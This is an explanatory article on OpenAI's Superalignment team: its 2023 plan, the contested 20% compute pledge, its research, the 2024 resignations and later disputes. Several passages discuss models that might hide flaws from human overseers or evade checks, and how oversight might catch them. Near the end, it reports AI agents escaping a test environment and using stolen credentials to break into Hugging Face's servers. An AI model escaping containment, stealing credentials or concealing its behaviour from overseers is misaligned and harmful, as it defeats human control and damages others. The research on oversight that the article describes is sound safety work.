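# OpenAI's Superalignment team: the 2023 safety pledge, the hiring call and the 2024 departures

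## The July 2023 announcement and the call for researchers

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to research how to ensure that AI systems far smarter than people do what people intend. It set a four-year deadline and pledged to the problem a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI closed the team. That same month, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. This shortfall led people to argue over whether the team was for research or mainly for recruiting and reputation.

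ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made OpenAI famous by mid-2023. Microsoft backed the company, as the South China Morning Post noted in its report on the announcement. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and investors' profits were capped. Jan Leike, who had headed OpenAI's alignment work since 2021, pointed to that structure in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said the board could decide not to deploy a model even when there was a commercial reason to deploy it.

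Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, even when they cannot check its work. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any human, which OpenAI distinguished from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained in its newsletter that month that an AGI would do well at a wide range of mental tasks, whereas a superintelligence might be to humans what humans are to chimps. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen superintelligence, the harder target, because they were so unsure how fast the technology would develop.

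### Why human feedback would stop working

The standard alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores are then used to train the first model. Leike had helped develop the method, and it worked better than he expected. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same summer, he recalled that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger but had not been trained with RLHF.

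Training a model on human preferences depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a later call for grant applications, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reader could reliably judge whether that code was safe to run, so human preferences could not usefully train the model that wrote it.

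Leike told 80,000 Hours that if people correct a model whenever they spot a bug, the model may learn to avoid writing bugs, or only to avoid writing bugs that people find. Both lessons fit the feedback equally well, and the two resulting models look the same as long as anyone is watching. Raters' ignorance also distorts the feedback. They reward false statements that they believe, and they cannot reliably reward a fact of biology that they never learned.

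### An AI system to do the research

Leike did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and he acknowledged that perhaps no human alive today could work it out. The team's first goal was an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research. The team would run it at enormous scale, with many copies working out how to align the next, somewhat more capable generation of models. That generation would then help align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike expected companies to train ever more capable models anyway, so he saw his team's job as making such a system trustworthy enough that people could rely on its research.

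OpenAI divided the work into developing a scalable training method, validating the resulting model, and stress-testing the whole procedure. The main idea for training was "scalable oversight", or using AI to help people judge AI. It rests on the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code, a critic model points to a suspected bug, and a person only has to confirm that the bug is real. OpenAI had already tested the idea in a randomised trial on text summaries, in which people who saw a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

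The team also had a way to estimate what a critic leaves out. Researchers plant flaws in some pieces of code and train one copy of a model to tell the flawed versions from the sound ones. They then ask another copy to write critiques. If the first copy flags a piece of code and the second mentions no problem, the model has information about the flaw that is missing from its critiques. Leike thought a large gap between what the model can detect and what its critiques mention would be very worrying. The test is useful for alignment research, where experts agree on few answers, because it does not need an expert to supply them.

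Oversight cannot cover everything, so the training work also studied whether a model trained on easy questions that people can mark generalises as intended to hard questions that they cannot. In a toy version, researchers labelled the examples in a dataset that a small model got right as "easy", trained a larger model only on those, and measured how it did on the rest.

Validation had to use different tools from training, because a model will pass a test it has trained against, which makes the result uninformative. For validation, the team hoped to automate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. OpenAI researchers had recently asked GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in the older and much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 identified, for example, a neuron that responded to text about Canada. By Leike's own account, most of the explanations were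 poor, but the method covered the entire network, which researchers could not have done by hand.

For the stress tests, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tools caught them. Leike wanted harmless stand-ins for dangerous behaviour, such as a model that tries to evade the checks on it and run a Python command that does nothing.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Leike that a system able to plan, have original ideas and think hard about how AI goes wrong may already be dangerous. If the team could align that system, he asked, what would be left for it to solve? Leike answered that the system could contribute a great deal through small, bounded tasks, such as reading a draft paper and suggesting the next experiments. People could combine many such tasks without ever training a system to pursue long-term goals. He added that the system could be less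 capable than it might have been, because it would not have to compete in the market. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project, and Leike agreed that the system would need that context in its instructions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is an AGI, and that if system A aligns B and B aligns C, flaws pass down the line as in a game of telephone. Nobody had the evidence to settle this in 2023. Leike called the order in which models would gain helpful and dangerous skills an empirical question. He could report only one trial, which did little to answer it. His colleagues had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to be useful.

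Leike nevertheless put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market stood at 15% on the much narrower question of whether the team would succeed within four years. To meet that mid-2027 deadline, Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would align the automated researcher, and to have the researcher mostly finished within three.

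The plan needed compute above all. Under the headline of the announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as aligning superintelligence, work to which it expected many teams to contribute. The two versions differ slightly in what they promise and to whom, which mattered once anyone tried to work out what the company owed the team.

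### Whom OpenAI wanted to hire

Much of the Superalignment team, and its central idea, predated the July 2023 announcement. Leike told AXRP that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two halves. "Practical alignment" had worked on the company's most capable models, GPT-4 in particular. When ChatGPT became a big product, that work spread to many other teams and came to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. "Scalable alignment", which dealt with problems that did not exist yet, became the Superalignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of the earlier team had joined, and that training AI systems to do alignment research had already been one of that team's three aims. The announcement added Sutskever, who had made the problem his core research focus, as well as the deadline, the compute pledge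 and the hiring drive.

OpenAI used about 150 of the announcement's roughly 900 words to ask for applicants. The first request comes in the lines under the headline, another comes halfway down, and the closing section, "Join us", contains little else. OpenAI aimed the appeal at people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!"

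That appeal rested on the claim that alignment is "fundamentally a machine learning problem". Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought the problem needed many disciplines and that other talents were equally scarce, and he advised people considering the job to look first at the British government's new AI taskforce. OpenAI's focus on machine learning researchers would be partly mistaken if its plan was wrong, but it fit the plan. Training critics, running large experiments and explaining hundreds of thousands of neurons is engineering work, and very few people anywhere had experience in alignment.

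Leike used the compute pledge to recruit researchers. In the launch thread that Mowshowitz reproduced, he invited readers to join "in researching how to best spend this compute". He then gave the two long interviews and asked listeners to apply in both. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours about two weeks after the announcement, said he hoped the episode would bring the team lots of great applications, and Leike said he hoped so too.

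The team had about 20 people that summer, and Leike expected at least 10 hires by the end of the year, for a total of about 30. He thought the team was unlikely to exceed 100 people within the four years. Further growth would come from automated researchers, and once those worked, he said, the compute could supply the equivalent of millions of staff.

He described three jobs for 80,000 Hours:

- Research engineers would build and debug the experiments, including large training runs on GPT-4.
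- Research scientists would do more of the thinking about which experiments to run, though OpenAI drew no sharp line between the two and expected both to write code.
- Research managers would turn a vague question into milestones and lead a group towards them.

None of the research roles required a PhD. Most of the people he hoped to hire had never worked on alignment, and he thought that might be an advantage, since they would see the problems afresh. Candidates might be engineers at technology companies, or people from other technical fields who had spent six months reimplementing published machine learning papers. He did require skill in coding and machine learning, and real concern for the problem. "If you're in doubt, please apply," he said. Applicants sent a CV and a few words on why they wanted the work, and those who passed the early screening had two to four technical interviews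 and one on cultural fit.

The pay was high, at $245,000 to $450,000 a year plus equity for the engineering job advertised in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Superalignment*. Mowshowitz pointed out that people who were then making AI more powerful could move to alignment without giving up money, interesting work or resources. Leike told applicants that the problem was not optional, that the team was serious about its four-year deadline, that it had "a lot of resources", and that OpenAI was "really backing" it. A researcher who took the job on those terms was relying on OpenAI to keep its promise about compute.

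Wiblin also asked whether the team needed people outside research. Leike said he would be excited for people who care about alignment to "just apply to OpenAI in whatever role". He named the groups that tested models for dangerous capabilities and fixed the safety failures of current ones. He also mentioned improving ChatGPT, legal work, communications and recruiting. For people who could not join OpenAI, he recommended Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and university groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford.

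### Grants for outside researchers

In December 2023 OpenAI extended its appeal to researchers outside the company with a $10 million grant programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, announced it on 14 December in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, on his website For Our Posterity, with applications due by 18 February. OpenAI offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants again needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The topics largely followed the team's own agenda, starting with scalable oversight, interpretability and how strong models generalise from weak supervision.

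OpenAI provided only part of the money for the programme, which it launched "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google. It did not say how much each contributed. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, contributed at least half, but gave no source.

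## What the 20% compute pledge meant and what the team received

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date". In both of his interviews that summer, Leike defined this as everything OpenAI had in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered, so compute it bought later fell outside the pledge. The pledge could easily be mistaken for a fifth of OpenAI's compute however large it grew. For example, Rob Wiblin said in his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview that OpenAI would be "giving over 20% of their computational resources" to the project.

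OpenAI did not promise all of this compute to the Superalignment team, either. Leike told Wiblin that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method, and a team that was good at running things at scale might then use much of the compute on it. This fits the longer version of the promise in the announcement, where OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but fits the short version less well, because OpenAI introduced the team and pledged the compute to "this effort" in the same sentence.

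Both versions of the pledge dedicated the compute to a narrow purpose, aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse and bias.

### What a fifth over four years could mean

The phrase "over the next four years" caused the most trouble. A person familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

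A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its fleet of chips doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. A unit-year is one unit running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
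| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the growing fleet (not what OpenAI promised) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |

The pledge comes to either 80 or 20 unit-years, depending on what "compute" means. If it means chips, a fifth of them set aside for four years supplies 80 unit-years. If it means an amount of calculation, such as what the 2023 stock could do in one year, a fifth is 20 unit-years, which OpenAI could use at any pace. Someone who expected a fifth of the growing fleet would have expected 15 times that smaller amount.

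Ten months after the announcement, anyone with OpenAI's usage records could have checked the first two readings. Under the first, work on superintelligence alignment should by then have used nearly 17 unit-years, and under the second about 4. Under the back-loaded reading, OpenAI could provide almost nothing until the fourth year, so nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the pledge. Compute that arrived so late would also have been of little use to a team that wanted to know within two years which of its techniques worked.

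### Leike's case for the figure

On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and plausibly more than all the others combined. But he said OpenAI also wanted to keep training state-of-the-art models, which takes a lot of compute, and people could have questioned whether the company would realistically deliver a much larger share.

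He also wanted so much compute because the team was betting on research methods that improve with more of it. More compute could produce better AI critics, help explain a larger network, or eventually run more copies of the automated researcher. The pledge let the team pursue these methods without worrying that it would lack the compute when one finally worked.

One of Wiblin's listeners pointed out that the pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, which might end up small next to OpenAI's total as that grew every year. The listener also raised the possibility that the company was increasing its investment in capabilities research much faster. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and that by this measure it was a big step up, "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". He added that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it.

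That is a fair answer to whether alignment research would get more compute than before, but the listener had asked a different question, and Leike never disputed that the share would shrink. This matters for his plan because the team's methods had to work on OpenAI's newest models, and if those models grow, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer experiments on them. Leike said the team could ask for more compute, and he was "pretty confident" that it could make a strong case if it had a good plan for using it.

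### What the team received

Kahn reported that the team got nothing close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. The team drew its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Between budget rounds, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

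Five sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. One said that the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true, since an existing shortage can get worse, but they suggest different causes. A shortage that began in November may have been fallout from a power struggle, while one that began in July would mean that OpenAI had never started to deliver the compute it pledged.

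Kahn's report shows that the team's own compute budget did not meet the most generous reading of the pledge. He published no figure for what the team received, so it may or may not have had 5%. Other teams' work on superintelligence alignment would also have counted towards the pledge, and Kahn did not report how much compute they used.

A low budget in the first year could have an innocent explanation, since the team's 25 people may not yet have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Leike said in July 2023 that none of their methods was ready to run at scale and that they still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely. The refusals are harder to explain this way, because the team was asking for more compute while it was still far below the promised level. One source said that the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas, and Leike wrote in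 his resignation posts that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Two former members have discussed the pledge under their own names. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had announced the grants programme, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a decision to not keep that commitment". This is a stronger claim than that the team received too little, because it means somebody at OpenAI chose to drop the pledge. Aschenbrenner did not say who decided or when, and he raised the subject by citing press reports. OpenAI had also recently fired him over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputed. But he had turned down close to $1 million in equity rather than sign an exit agreement, so he was freer to talk than many of his former colleagues.

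William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) supports the claim that the team had trouble getting resources, but not the 20% figure, because it doesn't mention that figure or compute.

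### OpenAI's later statements about the pledge

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was spending on AI safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep upholding the promise, NDTV reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted that at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources would go to "safety efforts across the entire company".

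Altman's phrase "across the entire company" was consistent with the announcement, which had mentioned many teams. But "safety efforts" was broader than the original pledge of compute for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI could also count work on the safety of ChatGPT under it. Altman also left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023, which Kwon had kept in his letter. The promise therefore sounded larger, even though its purpose was now much less specific. Neither Altman nor Kwon gave a figure for what OpenAI had spent so far.

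The loose version of the pledge may still have been online two years after the team ended. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a third-party record dated 12 May 2026, reproduces a passage from an OpenAI safety page in which the company describes the Superalignment team as if it still existed and says it is "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. If the record is accurate, OpenAI had left up a larger promise than the one it originally made.

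A separate 20% figure from August 2026 is easy to confuse with the pledge. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the compute used to run models rather than train them. The added compute is for a safeguard on present models, and OpenAI did not connect it with the 2023 pledge. The figure also can't be converted into a share of OpenAI's total compute, because the company did not say how much of the total it monitors, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

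### What the team produced

The team did publish research with the compute it had. Saunders managed a group of four who studied how features inside a language model behave in context, and their work led to an open-source tool called the "transformer debugger".

Leike co-wrote two more papers that came out in June 2024, a month after OpenAI closed the team. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues, broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. This went a step beyond the earlier explanations of GPT-2's neurons, because Leike had already told AXRP that single neurons were not quite the right thing to interpret. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, trained a model to criticise code, much as in Leike's simplest example of scalable oversight. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers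 preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time, though the model also reported bugs that did not exist.

The team's best-known result is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. Burns had led the team's work on generalisation since the summer. The paper studies a question related to Leike's toy version, which split problems into easy and hard ones. In the paper, the supervisor marks every problem but is less capable than the model it supervises and gets many answers wrong. People supervising a superintelligence would be in the same position. No superintelligence was available to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human.

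They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the larger model closed despite its bad teacher:

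performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed in its original training, and the flawed labels mainly showed it which task to do. The researchers then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for staying confident in its own answers when it disagreed with a label. With this change, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap, which brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5.

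The results were weaker on chess puzzles, where students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and in training a reward model for ChatGPT, where the student typically recovered only about 10%. The last result is a serious weakness because the reward model was the part of RLHF that the team most needed to replace.

Burns and colleagues also explained why the good results might not carry over to superintelligence. A future model will have read enormous amounts of human writing, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also seen people doing similar tasks in its training data, but nobody can provide examples of work beyond human ability. None of the students was trying to deceive its supervisor, one of the dangers that worried Leike most.

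Leike had planned for the team to train one model through this kind of generalisation and another through scalable oversight, and have each check the other's answers. The December paper was still far from that. Supervising a model whose work people cannot check remains an unsolved problem. When OpenAI described its alignment techniques in August 2026, it listed better reward models and training for honesty but not weak-to-strong training.

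## The May 2024 departures and the end of the team

The Superalignment team lost Ilya Sutskever six months before he formally left OpenAI. He sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company, and in November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman. The board chose him to tell Altman, Kahn reported. Tasha McCauley, another board member, explained the decision in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman was telling it, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Altman told the same court that he had not tried to deceive the board.

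OpenAI's staff rebelled against the firing, and Sutskever posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others who had helped remove him then gave up their board seats. According to some press reports, Sutskever led the team remotely after that, but Kahn's sources denied it and said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. Jan Leike was therefore the only active leader for about six of the team's ten months.

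The crisis also changed the board that Leike had described to applicants as a check on the company. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that three members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that the new members worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### The week of the resignations

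Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike then posted only the words "I resigned". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates that post to 15 May. He gave his reasons in a thread on Friday, 17 May. Kahn and some other reporters date his resignation to that Friday, but the earlier post shows that he had resigned by Wednesday.

News that OpenAI was disbanding the team came out on the same Friday. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs inside OpenAI. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to fold the team into its broader research. Individual projects could therefore continue, but nobody was now leading a separate group with a deadline and publicly promised compute.

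### What Leike and Sutskever wrote

Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about "the company's core priorities for quite some time" until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

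Leike also wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind". It had sometimes struggled for compute, and the research had become harder and harder to do. His complaint about compute is the best supported by other people, because Kahn's sources described the refused requests. The timing also fits the accounts of the five sources who said that access got worse after the board crisis. Leike's wording was milder than theirs, and he did not mention the 20% pledge.

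In his best-known line, Leike complained that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes" had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is harder to check, because he named no product that OpenAI had rushed and no process that it had skipped. He did not mention GPT-4o, a model with a lifelike voice that OpenAI had announced earlier that week, though readers could easily think of it. By his account, the safety culture was already slipping in the summer of 2023, yet he told applicants then that OpenAI was "really backing" his team. He may have expected the new team to be an exception, or he may have judged that period differently later.

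Leike ended the thread by asking OpenAI's employees to act with a seriousness appropriate to their work. He wrote that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them.

Unlike Leike, Sutskever used his farewell post to express confidence in OpenAI, which he expected to make AGI "both safe and beneficial". Popular Science wrote that he had left "allegedly over similar concerns" to Leike's, but he had given no such reason in public. His post is weak evidence either way, because six months earlier he had tried to remove the chief executive and then publicly regretted it, so he had reason to leave politely whatever he thought of the company's safety work.

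### The reply from Altman and Greg Brockman

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post on 18 May. They thanked him for his work and wrote that the company's safety efforts had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each new model. They defended OpenAI's record, saying it had called early for international governance of AGI and worked on how to test AI systems for catastrophic risks. They also accepted that meeting the company's safety standard might delay some releases.

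For the future, the two executives wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They argued that nobody had a proven plan for reaching AGI, so OpenAI should learn from experience. Kahn read this as a preference for testing models under development over theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe. But the executives also promised to continue safety research on different timescales.

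There is a reasonable case for their approach, since researchers can test a model that exists and fix what they find, whereas in 2024 nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence. But OpenAI had founded the team on the argument that methods that work on present models would fail once people could no longer judge a model's answers, and more testing of present models does not answer that argument. The team's work was not especially theoretical, either. Its weak-to-strong experiments, for example, used GPT-4 to study a problem that the team expected with later models. Altman and Brockman did not respond to Leike's complaint about compute.

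### The exit agreements

Many people who left OpenAI could not speak as freely as Leike did. The company made departing employees sign a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. If they broke that promise or even acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kahn reported that OpenAI had also told employees they would forfeit the equity if they refused to sign.

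That equity could be worth a great deal, as it was for Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign. The ban on mentioning the clause meant outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had signed. It also helps explain why Kahn's sources on the compute pledge stayed anonymous.

The news site Vox reported the terms in the same week as the resignations. Altman posted that he had not known about the provision on vested equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity under the clause, that the company was already fixing its exit papers, and that any worried former employee could contact him. OpenAI may well never have used the clause, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

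OpenAI changed the terms later that month. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause bound both sides. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork. Former employees could now criticise OpenAI's priorities, but they still had to protect confidential information, such as its records of compute use.

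### Where the researchers went

Before the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. There he set out to lead work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, the core of his plan at OpenAI. In June, Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product.

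More researchers left over the summer. Goldman's list from August 2024 includes Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong research, as well as Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told her that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained. His figures covered the whole company, not only former Superalignment members, and he no longer worked there when he gave them.

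Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences, and he suspected many of the others who left agreed. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what OpenAI published. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

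Schulman's departure does not fit Kokotajlo's explanation. He took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, and in August he also moved to Anthropic. But he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and he described the company's leaders as committed to that research. Kokotajlo said that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, and that some former Superalignment members had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could work on similar projects.

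### Later safety teams

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. Its role was to oversee the company's work, so it did not replace a research team. That August, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI security, to its board.

OpenAI later disbanded two other teams that dealt with the long-term effects of AGI. Campbell belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI dissolved it in late 2024. In September 2024, the company created a small Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam, mainly to explain and promote its mission to staff and the public. It disbanded that team in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist.

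Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, in teams that included safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. That experience began in August 2024, after the Superalignment team had closed, so he could not testify at first hand about how the company had treated the team. His figure of 200 also cannot be compared directly with Kokotajlo's 16, because the safeguards Kolter described were safety training and the monitoring of released models, whereas Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the risks of AGI.

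OpenAI continued to pursue automated research after the team ended, but with a broader aim. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike had wanted his narrower version mostly finished by mid-2026, and OpenAI's new date is later than even the old team's deadline for aligning superintelligence. A general AI researcher could work on alignment, but it could also speed up capabilities research, and which it did first would matter a great deal to Leike's plan.

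### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs its competitor xAI, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His lawyers called Campbell as a witness in May 2026. She testified that during her years at OpenAI it had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it let the members look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that kind of work.

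Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that OpenAI needed large amounts of compute, like those Microsoft supplied, to develop commercial AI products. This helped the defence, which argued that OpenAI could not have raised enough money without a for-profit business. But she added that such compute was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony also wrongly puts the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024. Several news organisations reported the closure in May of that year. The mistake may have been hers or the reporter's.

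Musk's lawyer Steven Molo came closer than Leike had to giving a concrete example of products taking priority over safety. He alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume the allegations were true, so Schizer's answer is not evidence for them.

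The jury never ruled on such matters. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members found that Musk had filed his suit too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Michigan Public (2026) wrote that the jury had "sidestepped questions at the heart of Musk's case", including whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission. Musk said he would appeal.

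OpenAI won the case, but neither outcome would have settled whether it had kept its promises on safety. The judge had told both sides that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). The claims before the jury were about a charity and the people who had allegedly profited from it, not the compute pledge.

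### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

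OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a statement from the company that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe any of the violations.

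*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) relays a more detailed account from The Wall Street Journal. In September, a news article described the design of OpenAI's new Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages.

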